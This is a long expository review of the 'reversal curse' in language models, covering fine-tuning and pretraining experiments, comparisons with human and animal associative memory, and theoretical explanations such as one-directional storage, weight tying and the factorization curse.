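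But a prompt of this kind includes both the fact and the words of the answer, which the original test left out. A multiple-choice question can include the answer without the fact. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) used such questions in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* to test six chat models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the name-first and description-first celebrities, but not the both-orders subset, and asked about every fact both as an open question and with four options.

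The table gives the range of scores across the six models. Open questions are scored by how many words of the correct answer appear in the response. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25%.

| Training order | Question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward: name given | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Reverse: description given | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
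| Description first | Forward: description given | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Reverse: name given | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

On multiple-choice questions, the models answered reverse questions about name-first facts roughly as well as forward ones. For description-first facts, they scored close to chance in both directions. A model that could name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* without any options could not pick the same name from a list of four.

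Lin and colleagues attribute this pattern to a "thinking bias" toward names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Even when the question gave a description and the training documents put the description first, the recalled fact began with a name 70.5–89.0% of the time. In one case, Llama 2 13B began with Xavier Pendleton, wrongly recalled him as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and chose him over Uriah Hawthorne. Measurements of the models' internal activity also showed that names influenced the final choice more than descriptions did.

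Lin and colleagues take the successes to show that a model can understand that a name and a description belong to the same person, and that its weakness is in backward recall. Their evidence is convincing for weak recall but less so for understanding. A model trained on name-first facts can take each of the four names, recall its description in the forward direction, and compare that with the description in the question. This gives the right answer without any stored link from description to name, so a lookup table with one-directional entries could support it. Lin and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that the models choose whichever name appeared most often with the description. They point out that this doesn't explain the failures on description-first facts, where the name and description appeared together just as often.

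Further training did little to remove the bias. Extending training on the description-first facts from 3 to 20 passes through the data left multiple-choice accuracy near chance. Adding solved multiple-choice questions about a separate group of celebrities mostly helped with questions about that group. Lin and colleagues did not establish where the bias comes from or test the leading commercial models of the time.

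### A failure of abstraction or a fact about storage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, gave the harshest reading of the result in a 2023 essay. He argued that language models cannot take an abstraction they handle in one context and apply it in another. Their training text must contain a vast number of symmetrical relationships, yet they still fail on new ones. Marcus had predicted this sort of failure in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, arguing that such networks have no explicit variables. A program with variables can apply a rule such as "if *x* is *y*, then *y* is *x*" to any *x* and *y*, including new ones.

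Marcus traces the problem to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that thought is systematic, so anyone who can understand *a* in relation to *b* should also be able to understand *b* in relation to *a*. GPT-3's success in context complicates this argument, since the model does seem able to handle both relations when the fact is in the prompt. Marcus regards this as matching a template and says that a system shouldn't need the fact repeated there. That demand is reasonable, but a model could fail to retrieve the fact from its weights and still be able to represent the relation.

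Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, were less surprised. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Othello-GPT probes, commented on the LessWrong post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues. In his view, the model has an entry that takes A as input and outputs B. An entry from B to A would be separate, and training on "A is B" does not push the model to form it. Nanda thinks people find the result surprising because symmetry is intuitive to them and they are used to language models doing impressive things.

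Nanda and Marcus agree on much of the diagnosis. Nanda also says that a stored fact involves no variables that can take arbitrary values, although he thinks models can use something like variables in context. They disagree mainly about whether a good model ought to store facts differently. Nanda's explanation fits the experiments well, but he offered it as an intuition about how such networks work, and the celebrity results alone cannot confirm the details.

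In the same discussion, the writer Gwern suggested that a logical ideal may not be worth much if a system can fall short of it without performing worse at anything important. One of the paper's authors replied that a link back from B to A is useful even when a relation isn't symmetrical. Someone who reads that A is the mother of B has good reason to expect A's name in other sentences about B. This reply is persuasive because it rests on better text prediction rather than logic.

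Another objection is that ordinary sentences with "is" are often not reversible. A commenter pointed out that "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple". *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) makes the same point about sentences that look symmetrical. Saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness means something quite different from saying the reverse. A model trained on such language might therefore be right not to reverse every sentence.

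This could help explain why models don't acquire a general habit of reversal, but it doesn't account for the celebrity results. Each description was meant to identify one person. As Evans replied to a similar objection, even a model that was uncertain whether a fact could be reversed should have made the correct name somewhat more probable. The likelihood test showed no such increase.

The same test helps address a caveat in "The Reversal Curse" that language models predict what people would write, not what is true. A commenter extended this, suggesting that if thousands of people wrote "A is B" and nobody wrote "B is A", a good imitator might infer that it shouldn't write the reversed sentence. But the test prompts already put the description first and needed only a name to complete them. A general tendency to avoid that order would not explain why the correct name was no more probable than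 a random one. The model would have to suppress the correct name in particular, which is possible but seems far-fetched.

In the abstract in the LessWrong post, Berglund and colleagues called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction". They later removed that phrase from the abstract of the published paper, where they mention only the failure to generalize a common pattern in the training text.

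### Do people reverse what they learn?

People also find some things harder to recall backward, such as the alphabet or a memorized poem. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem? (2023)*, a blog post from soon after the paper, suggests that human memory may work much like a language model, with people searching for contextual clues until a fact comes to mind. Marcus rejects this as an excuse, arguing that nobody would accept a calculator that was slow at the sums people find difficult. His reply is fair if the question is how useful language models are, but the comparison is still informative about whether one-directional storage is a normal result of learning.

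Learning "A is B" is more like memorizing a pair of words than memorizing a poem, which is a long sequence. Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* reviews experiments in which people study word pairs and then recall one word when given the other. Most of these experiments show little or no difference between forward and backward recall. Differences appear under some conditions, such as when people practice producing only the second word. Nouns are also better cues than adjectives, regardless of which came first during study. This loosely resembles the special role of names in the multiple-choice tests.

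People could score equally in both directions because they store a pair as a single link, or because they have two separate links that are about equally strong on average. To distinguish these possibilities, Kahana tested each pair in both directions. If the links were independent, success in one direction would not predict success in the other for the same pair. The correlation was close to one, which suggests that people store the pair as a unit they can recall from either end. This may not hold for all material, since *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that people's forward and backward associations can change separately when the words are related in meaning.

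Critics have also asked whether experimenters accidentally teach people both directions. Chartier and Fagot reviewed 37 human studies of associative symmetry and found methodological problems in nearly all of them. Many displayed both items at once, and others used instructions that hinted at a two-way relationship. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, designed a task to avoid these problems. Participants learned which picture went with which pattern, but reversing a pairing would sometimes lead to a wrong answer. People did worse on those trials, even when the first item disappeared a second before the choices came up. They apparently reversed the pairings even though they lost points by doing so. Pigeons in an earlier version of the experiment showed no such effect.

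Monkeys seem to resemble language models more closely than people do. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) exposed 31 people and two macaques to pairs of images and sounds in a fixed order over three days, then scanned their brains for signs of surprise when an item came with the wrong partner. The human brains responded to wrong pairings in both the learned order and the reverse, while the macaques' brains responded only in the learned order. Two animals are too few for a firm conclusion, but the paper also describes an experiment with 20 baboons that had learned pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy. When the order was reversed, their accuracy fell to 54%, where chance was 50%. They relearned the original pairs in the new order slightly better than they learned new combinations, so some trace of the pairing had survived. The likelihood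 test showed no comparable trace in GPT-3.

None of these experiments closely matches the celebrity test, in which the model has to produce a full name. A commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would have the same trouble as GPT-4 with Mary Lee Pfeiffer, because they remember her as a fact about Tom Cruise. Another expected the opposite, since people can often recognize a name that they couldn't have produced. A simple test would be to ask one group of people who Tom Cruise's mother is and another group who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

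Evans suggested in the same discussion that people may also learn facts in one direction at first, then rehearse them in both. A student of Spanish, for example, might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". He described this idea as highly speculative. The brain scans are some evidence against it, because people reversed the pairs without being asked to learn or repeat them, although they could have rehearsed silently.

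## Reversal failures on real facts and in pretraining

The celebrity experiments fine-tuned pretrained models on a few thousand short sentences. The models' failure to reverse those facts could be a side effect of fine-tuning, or of a dataset too small and uniform to teach them much. Researchers have since looked for the same failure in facts that models learned during pretraining and have mostly found it, although it is much milder in recent models than in GPT-4.

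### Celebrities and their parents

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. Because a parent may have several children, they asked each question ten times and counted a pair as correct if any of the answers named the celebrity. GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of the pairs.

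These figures describe a model from 2023, and the list contains only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered in the forward direction. Its forward score on them is 100% by construction, which can create a gap where none exists. If GPT-4 could answer 79% of questions in each direction, and success in one direction were independent of success in the other, it would score 100% forward and 79% in reverse on the selected pairs. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain a reverse score of 33%.

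The choice of celebrities is a more serious problem, because every forward question gives GPT-4 a famous person's name, while most reverse questions give it an obscure one. Several people may share the obscure name, and text about a film star's mother usually mentions the star first. Berglund and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training text rarely put the parent first, but they couldn't check this and call their conclusions tentative.

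GPT-4's gap might have come from training to protect privacy, so Berglund and colleagues repeated the test with Meta's Llama-1 base models, which had no fine-tuning to follow instructions or decline requests. All of them were much better at identifying the parent than the child. Privacy training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the Llama models' training text presumably also contained more about the celebrities than about their parents.

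### Biographies learned from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li avoided the uncertainty about training data by creating all of it themselves. In two papers from 2023, they trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The basic version began with the person's full name and used pronouns after that.

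Before testing reversal, they checked whether the models could answer forward questions. They pretrained a model on everyone's biography, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked about the other half. The model had therefore been trained on many questions of the same kind, but had to get the answers from the biographies. The table shows the results for a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters.

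| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Forward questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorized the text almost perfectly. Where a fact appeared in a biography, the model predicted its first token correctly more than 99% of the time. But it couldn't answer most questions about the same facts. It did best on birth dates, with 33% correct, probably because the birth date always came directly after the name. More training didn't help, and neither did using a larger model trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies.

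To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to predict a person's employer from the model's internal vectors at different points in the biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe was right only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, it was right almost every time as soon as the person's name had appeared. The first model seems to have linked the employer to a combination of details from earlier sentences, such as a certain birth date followed by a certain university, which a question containing only the name didn't provide.

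This supports part of the lookup-table account, because a model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to retrieve it when asked a reasonable question. But it also shows that the training text affects which cue retrieves the fact. Varying the wording and order of the biographies breaks the link between a fact and the sentence before it, leaving the name as the only reliable cue. When some people had many varied biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about others who had only one. Mixing the questions into pretraining helped too, raising accuracy to 86.6% with a single biography per person.

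### Searching for a name

None of this variety helped with reverse questions. In their companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model facts about a person and asked for the name, a task they call inverse search. The hardest version gave only a birth date, which several people might share. The easiest gave all six facts and asked only for the first name, one of 400. Accuracy was close to zero even on the easiest version. The result held for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs, including models about 5.5 times as large trained on data about up to five million people.

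The models had far more opportunity to learn reversal than GPT-3 had in the celebrity experiment. Their training included reverse questions with answers for half the people (50,000 in the basic version). They could learn those answers but still couldn't find the names of the other half. With forward questions, training on half the people did prepare a model to answer questions about the rest, provided the biographies were varied enough.

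This result, like the reversed instructions, is still compatible with the compressor account, because memorizing the answers takes little space. Recording which of 50,000 names belongs to which set of facts takes about 700,000 bits, less than 1% of what a 124-million-parameter model can hold at two bits per parameter. The result is harder to reconcile with a world model.

Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some of the facts before the person's name. In one version, the name didn't appear until the last sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that finding the name is then no longer a reverse question.

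Repeating the name didn't have the same effect. In one dataset, every sentence began with the full name, so a birth date in one sentence often came before the name in the next, but reverse accuracy remained near zero. This is probably because the model could copy the name from earlier in the biography and never had to recall it from the birth date. This fits the finding in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) that reversal requires training in which the model has to predict the source.

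Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on text that had probably appeared many times in its training data. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li treat this test only as an illustration, since few people could recite a novel backward either. With the Bible, GPT-4 could find the verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that new number. Each step used a link that the training text had presented in the direction needed.

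Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models trained from left to right cannot perform inverse search unless the data already contain the reversed fact. That is a broad claim to base on small models and formulaic biographies. But the experiments show that the failure isn't specific to fine-tuning, since these models learned all their facts during pretraining.

### How word order changes a document's influence

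*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated how individual training documents affect the answers of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, because retraining a large model to measure one document's effect would be far too expensive. An influence function estimates how much more or less likely a model would be to give an answer if its training data had included one more copy of a document. A high score means the extra copy would make the answer more likely.

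The calculation combines the effect of the document on the weights with the effect of the weights on the answer. In its classical form, the influence of a document *z* on a quantity *f*, such as the log-probability of an answer, is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

Here *θ* stands for the weights and *L* for the model's prediction error on the document. The gradient ∇*L* measures how that error changes with each weight, and training would push the weights in the opposite direction, −∇*L*. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the error over the whole training set, and its inverse adjusts the size and direction of that push. The gradient ∇*f* measures how the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. Grosse and colleagues approximated this formula because *H* is far too large to compute for a language model.

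*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports an effect of word order in the training documents that most influenced the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". These documents consistently mentioned the first president before Washington's name. For the larger models, this was true even when the wording varied a great deal.

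To test the pattern, Grosse and colleagues invented Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured how much various sentences about him influenced the model's tendency to complete the description with his name. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply. Deleting the reference to Astrobia's first president left the remaining influence unchanged, so it didn't depend on the description. The reversed sentence apparently made the name "Zorald Pfaff" a little more probable in general, without linking it to the presidency. The celebrity experiment used random names to make the same distinction. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave similar results.

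Word order also mattered in translation, so the effect isn't limited to names and descriptions. When the task was to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential documents mostly contained English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Putting the Mandarin first usually cut a document's influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example the score fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

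Grosse and colleagues suggest that reversal fails because a model starts in its lower layers to represent words it has already read, but works out the details of its next prediction in its upper layers. Training on a sentence that starts with "George Washington" would therefore change how the model processes the name as input without making it better at producing the name later.

The influence scores add evidence from models trained on ordinary pretraining text, which the celebrity and biography experiments did not provide. But the scores estimate how a small amount of extra training would change a finished model. They cover only the feed-forward layers and could miss slower changes, such as the model reorganizing its representations during training. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to generalize across word orders in this way. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments make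 that less likely, at least for small models, because they covered all of training and found no such change.

### Reverse questions in newer models

The basic experiment still produces the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained one-billion-parameter model on forward facts alone, and it answered almost no reverse questions. They could improve its reverse answers only by changing the training data.

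Newer models do much better on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using forward and reverse questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A forward question might ask where Oasis played its first concert, and the reverse question which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

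Calderon and colleagues wanted to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't recall. They gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the weights, if the model was right more than half the time in either test. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts.

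When GPT-5 had to respond immediately, it correctly answered 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had encoded. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the exception. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its scores rose to roughly 95% on forward questions and 93% on reverse questions, narrowing the gap from nine points to two.

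GPT-5 may have reached these scores by learning each fact separately in both directions rather than by learning to reverse it. Calderon and colleagues labeled a question forward or reverse according to the order of the two items in one Wikipedia article, but other documents in the training data may have given the same fact in the opposite order. The scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 33% on celebrities' parents, because the facts and the scoring are different. They do show that, for facts prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia, the reversal curse now causes a modest loss of accuracy.

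As in the earlier tests by Lin and colleagues, the disadvantage disappeared when the models chose from a list of answers. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than the forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. In both sets of tests, though, a model could check each option using only the forward link.

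Reasoning might help for a similar reason. A model that can't get from the Boardwalk club to Oasis could think of bands from Manchester and check where each first played. Calderon and colleagues prefer the explanation that reasoning helps a model reach a fact it has already stored. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of encoded facts that they couldn't recall immediately, but at most 20% of facts they hadn't encoded. This is good evidence that the stored fact matters, but a search through candidates would also depend on having the forward fact, so the result doesn't rule out such a search. Calderon and colleagues also argue that these questions need no complex reasoning because each concerns a single fact. That is less convincing for reverse questions, where reasoning could make up for a missing link, as it did when GPT-4 used verse numbers.

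### Famous facts and obscure ones

If models learn each direction of a fact separately, that would help explain why results differ for invented and real facts. Berglund and colleagues suggested in 2023 that large training sets might hide the reversal curse, because useful information tends to appear many times and in different orders. Suppose one mention in ten puts the target before the source. A fact with 10,000 mentions would have about 1,000 in the reverse order, probably enough for a model to learn that direction too. A fact with 20 mentions would have only two. A model could know both facts well in the forward direction but answer the reverse question only about the first.

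Whether a model can recall the fact depends on how often the training text states it in the order the question requires, not on how famous either person is. Even a model trained on a very large dataset could therefore fail to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. A fact counted as recalled only if the model could answer questions about it in both directions and in different wordings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reversal. It does show that obscurity now affects whether the model can recall a fact much more than whether it has stored it. Reasoning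 raised recall by 20.1 points for the obscure facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones, leaving a gap of about 12 points.

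## Why next-token training stores a fact in one direction

If a model learns each direction of a fact separately, training on "A is B" must change something the model uses only to answer the forward question. We can see what that is in a model small enough to train by hand.

### One training step on a table of scores

Suppose there are only four items, A, B, C and D, and the whole model is a table of scores *W*. Each row stands for a cue and each column for an answer, so *W*[A, B] is the score for answering B when given A. The softmax function turns the scores in a row into probabilities:

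p(*y* | *x*) = exp(*W*[*x*, *y*]) / Σ exp(*W*[*x*, *z*]), summing over all four answers *z*.

Every score starts at zero, so every answer has a probability of 25%. The training text is "A then B", and training reduces the error −log p(B | A). The gradient for the score of answer *y* in row A is p(*y* | A), minus 1 if *y* is B. The gradient is zero in every other row because p(B | A) doesn't depend on those scores. With a learning rate of 1, a single step raises the score for B in row A by 0.75 and lowers the other three scores in that row by 0.25.

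| Cue | Scores for A, B, C, D after the step | Probabilities of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 | 17.5%, 47.5%, 17.5%, 17.5% |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |

Rows C and D stay at zero too. Further training steps push p(B | A) toward 100% but never change row B, so A remains no more likely than C or D as an answer to the reverse question. Adding "C then D" and "D then C" to the training text wouldn't help, since those sentences change only rows C and D, and the table cannot store a general rule about reversing facts.

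A neural network might behave differently from the pure lookup table described above, because it uses the same weights to respond to many cues.

### Separate vectors for cues and answers

A small step toward a real network is to replace the table with vectors. Each item *x* gets an input vector *u*ₓ for when it is the cue and an output vector *v*ₓ for when it is the answer. The score for answering *y* when given *x* is the dot product *u*ₓ · *v*ᵧ, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A training step on "A then B" with learning rate *η* then makes these changes:

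- *u*ₐ moves by *η*(*v*ʙ − Σ p(*y* | A) *v*ᵧ), toward B's output vector and away from the average output vector.
- *v*ʙ moves by *η*(1 − p(B | A)) *u*ₐ, toward A's input vector.
- The output vector of every other item *y* moves by −*η* p(*y* | A) *u*ₐ, away from A's input vector.

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, derived the equivalent updates for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. There too, a training step changes the output vectors of the entire vocabulary but only the current word's input vector.

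The score for the reverse question is *u*ʙ · *v*ₐ. Training leaves B's input vector unchanged. It changes A's output vector only as a wrong answer to the cue A, and it moves the output vectors of C and D in the same direction. The reverse score therefore changes by −*η* p(A | A) *u*ₐ · *u*ʙ. If the model gave A, C and D equal probability of following A, their scores as answers to B all change by the same amount. A's score then doesn't rise relative to a random alternative's, which matches what Berglund and colleagues found when they compared the correct celebrity with a random one.

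A model gets better at the reverse question only if training requires it to predict A. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this on models that could otherwise reverse facts, with accuracies between 17% and 100% depending on the dataset and method. When they changed the training so that the models never had to predict A, reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they could run the test.

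### What it would cost to share the vectors

Now suppose each item has just one vector *s*, used in both roles. The score for B given A is *s*ₐ · *s*ʙ, which equals the score for A given B, *s*ʙ · *s*ₐ. Any training step that raises one raises the other, so the model also learns the reverse of every fact it learns.

Sharing vectors between input and output also reverses associations that should run in only one direction. After learning that "Francisco" often follows "San", the model would give "San" an equally high score after "Francisco". The score for a word following itself is *s*ₓ · *s*ₓ, the squared length of its vector, which can't be negative. Words rarely appear twice in a row, so training pushes these lengths toward zero. Press and Wolf attribute this argument to Goldberg and Levy, who made it about word2vec, a program that learns word vectors with no layers between input and output.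 When Press and Wolf made word2vec share its vectors, the correlation between its similarity scores and human judgments dropped from 0.66 to 0.50 on one standard test and from 0.41 to 0.12 on a test of verbs.

The argument doesn't carry over to networks with layers between the two vectors, because the layers can transform a word's vector before the model compares it with the possible answers. Sharing the vectors improved predictions in the recurrent networks Press and Wolf trained, and it reduced one of them from 66 to 51 million parameters. Weight tying, as this is called, is still common. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 tie their vectors, while DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B do not. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that tying still makes the early layers contribute less, because training shapes the shared vectors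 mostly for their output role.

Weight tying in this form does not remove the reversal curse, since Ma and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3.2 failed to reverse facts. The layers that make sharing workable also break the symmetry. In the simplest case, they act like a matrix *M* between the two vectors, and the forward score *s*ₐᵀ*M* *s*ʙ equals the reverse score *s*ʙᵀ*M* *s*ₐ for every pair only if *M* is symmetric.

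### A theorem about the matrix in between

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that training leaves this matrix asymmetric in two simple models. Their bilinear model scores the answer *y* after the cue *x* as *x*ᵀΘ*y*, where *x* and *y* are fixed random *d*-dimensional vectors. Each token has the same vector whether it is the cue or the answer, and training changes only the matrix Θ.

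If every vector had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, *x*ᵀΘ*y* would be one entry of Θ and the reverse score would be the entry across the diagonal, just as in the table *W*. Random vectors with many components behave almost the same way because they are nearly perpendicular. A training step on "*x* then *y*" changes the reverse score by an amount proportional to *x* · *y*, which is close to zero.

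The training data consist of pairs such as authors and their books. All the pairs but one appear in both orders, and the model has to reverse the last one. Let *L* be the training error and *L*ʳᵉᵛ the error on the missing reverse statement. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and at every time *t* during training,

*L*ʳᵉᵛ(*t*) / *L*ʳᵉᵛ(0) ≥ (*L*(*t*) / *L*(0))^*ε*.

The number *ε* can be arbitrarily close to zero if *d* is large enough. With *ε* = 0.01, for example, training could cut the error on the training data to a thousandth of its initial value while the reverse error stayed above 93% of its own initial value. The theorem also covers a pretrained model if it initially gives the new pairs between half and twice the chance probability.

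Their other model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows are tokens for a relation and its inverse. The proof for this model needs more assumptions, mainly that the combined weights start at zero, that the learning rate lies within a certain range, and that the last token of the prompt cannot attend to itself. Under these conditions, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 for every sentence in the training data, but never exceeds 1/*M* for the missing reverse sentences, where *M* is the vocabulary size.

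The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about attention. When the model predicts the third token, the arrow is the last token of the prompt, so the model can attend only to the entity before it. The arrow drops out of the formula, and the model must make the same prediction after "A →" as after "A ←". It couldn't learn that one relation undoes the other even from a million examples. The theorem therefore covers a model very close to the table *W* and can't establish that transformers in general are unable to learn reversal. Ma and colleagues prove a similar failure for a one-layer model in which the relation does affect the prediction and the weight matrix is a product of two others, although their theorem assumes training data with no reversed facts.

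Zhu and colleagues also tested larger models, without relying on these assumptions. They trained a 24-layer transformer, built like GPT-2, on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. Over ten runs, the model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform random guess on the 60 missing reversals. As predicted, the scores linking individual tokens were high for every link in the training data and close to zero for the missing ones. The curse disappeared when the researchers put the facts in the model's context, as it had for GPT-3. Their analysis also predicts that a model trained separately on "A → B" and "B → C" won't connect A directly to C, which is relevant to two-hop questions.

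### When transformers do learn reversal

A later result limits how far the theorem can be extended. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained ordinary transformers on facts in which each entity and each relation was a single token with its own vector. The setup resembles that of Zhu and colleagues, but with six pairs of relations, between 2,500 and 100,000 entities whose facts appeared in both orders, and three million training steps.

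These models learned to reverse new facts. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking. The score is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, and even one-layer transformers did well. Scores were generally higher with more entities, as we would expect from the compressor account. So gradient descent on next-token prediction can find a general rule for reversal, even though no single step on "A is B" stores "B is A".

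Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, with ten entities sharing each first name and ten sharing each last name. Reverse accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of the number of layers or whether the models tied their vectors. This result is harder to explain with the compressor account, because the both-orders data contained 50,000 entities and the rule would have been just as useful.

Wang and Sun think that the model fails to connect two representations of the same entity. The lower layers build one from the tokens of a name in the input, and the upper layers form another when the model is about to produce that name. When an entity is a single token, its vectors are ready-made representations that the model can link. For longer names, the model has to build both representations, and training on forward facts does little to make them match. Grosse and colleagues had suggested a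 similar explanation for why word order affects a document's influence. Wang and Sun also attribute the reversal curse to interference. Similar names activate some of the same weights, so learning about one person disrupts what the model has stored about another. They call these explanations conjectures, though the contrast between one-token and two-token names is strong evidence that the form of the name matters.

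### One joint distribution, fitted in one order

The same failure has a description in terms of probability that doesn't depend on the network's design. The probability that a name *a* and a description *b* occur together can be written in two ways:

p(*a*, *b*) = p(*a*) p(*b* | *a*) = p(*b*) p(*a* | *b*).

The joint probability of a name *a* and a description *b* can be written as p(*a*) × p(*b* | *a*) or as p(*b*) × p(*a* | *b*). If a collection contains 1,000 people equally often, each with a unique description, both products equal 1/1,000 × 1 for a matching pair. Next-token training on name-first sentences fits p(*a*) and p(*b* | *a*). A perfect reasoner could calculate p(*a* | *b*) from these, but the network has to produce it by a separate computation with a different input, and nothing in training makes the two products equal. Each product is a factorization of the joint distribution,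 so Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) named the problem the factorization curse in *The Factorization Curse*. A sentence of *D* tokens has *D*! factorizations, one for each order in which the tokens can be predicted, and left-to-right training fits only one of them. For ten tokens, there are more than 3.6 million.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also attributes the curse to a one-directional training signal, which models trained to fill in blanks anywhere in a text don't have.

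The equation makes the model look more inconsistent than it is. In the equation, p(*a* | *b*) is the probability that a name came before a given description, but a reverse question asks the model for a name that comes after the description, in a different sentence. If no such sentence occurs in the training text, a model can predict that text perfectly and still give any answer to the question. The curse therefore isn't an error by the standard of the training objective, which may be why more training doesn't fix it. Kitouni and colleagues accept that the match is only approximate, but assume that the differences in wording matter little compared with the entities and relations. That seems reasonable for questions about facts.

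Kitouni and colleagues tested their explanation on several tasks. In the simplest, each fact pairs an invented key with an invented value, each two tokens long. They trained models on all the pairs and some of the questions, then tested them on the remaining questions. Another task repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's test of finding a person's name from their birth date, using 10,000 invented people. The table gives the results for models with ordinary left-to-right training.

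| Task | Forward accuracy | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 100% | 0% |
| Names and birth dates | 100% | 0% |
| WikiReversal, model with about 100 million parameters | 14% | 4.3% |
| WikiReversal, Mistral 7B | 21% | 5.2% |

WikiReversal is the most realistic of these. Kitouni and colleagues built it from Wikipedia passages with labeled entities and relations, keeping only facts whose source entity appears before the target in the passage. One passage describes the Italian financier Agostino Magliani as a native of Laurino. The forward question is where he was born, and the reverse question is who was born in Laurino. The models trained on all the passages and on 80% of the questions in both directions. A model that learned to fill in randomly chosen blanks did better on the reverse questions than a next-token model of similar size, but still scored only 7.9%.

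Part of the gap probably comes from ambiguous questions. Each question has a unique answer within the dataset, but surely more than one person was born in Laurino, and the scoring accepts only Magliani. A reverse question about who holds the title of Grand Ayatollah has the same problem. But Mistral's reverse accuracy was about the same at the start of fine-tuning, so it learned almost nothing about the reverse questions from the passages that brought its forward accuracy to 21%. Kitouni and colleagues suspect that it got a few right because its pretraining text gave those facts in the opposite order.

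They also checked what happens when a model reverses facts too readily, which is the danger with shared vectors. The facts in this task form chains, with A related to B and B to C, so a question about B has a different correct answer in each direction. One model trained on extra copies of the facts with the entities in reverse order, but without a marker showing the reversal. It answered about half the questions correctly, and 44% of the time it gave the entity from the wrong side of the chain. Marking the reversed copies raised accuracy to 100%.

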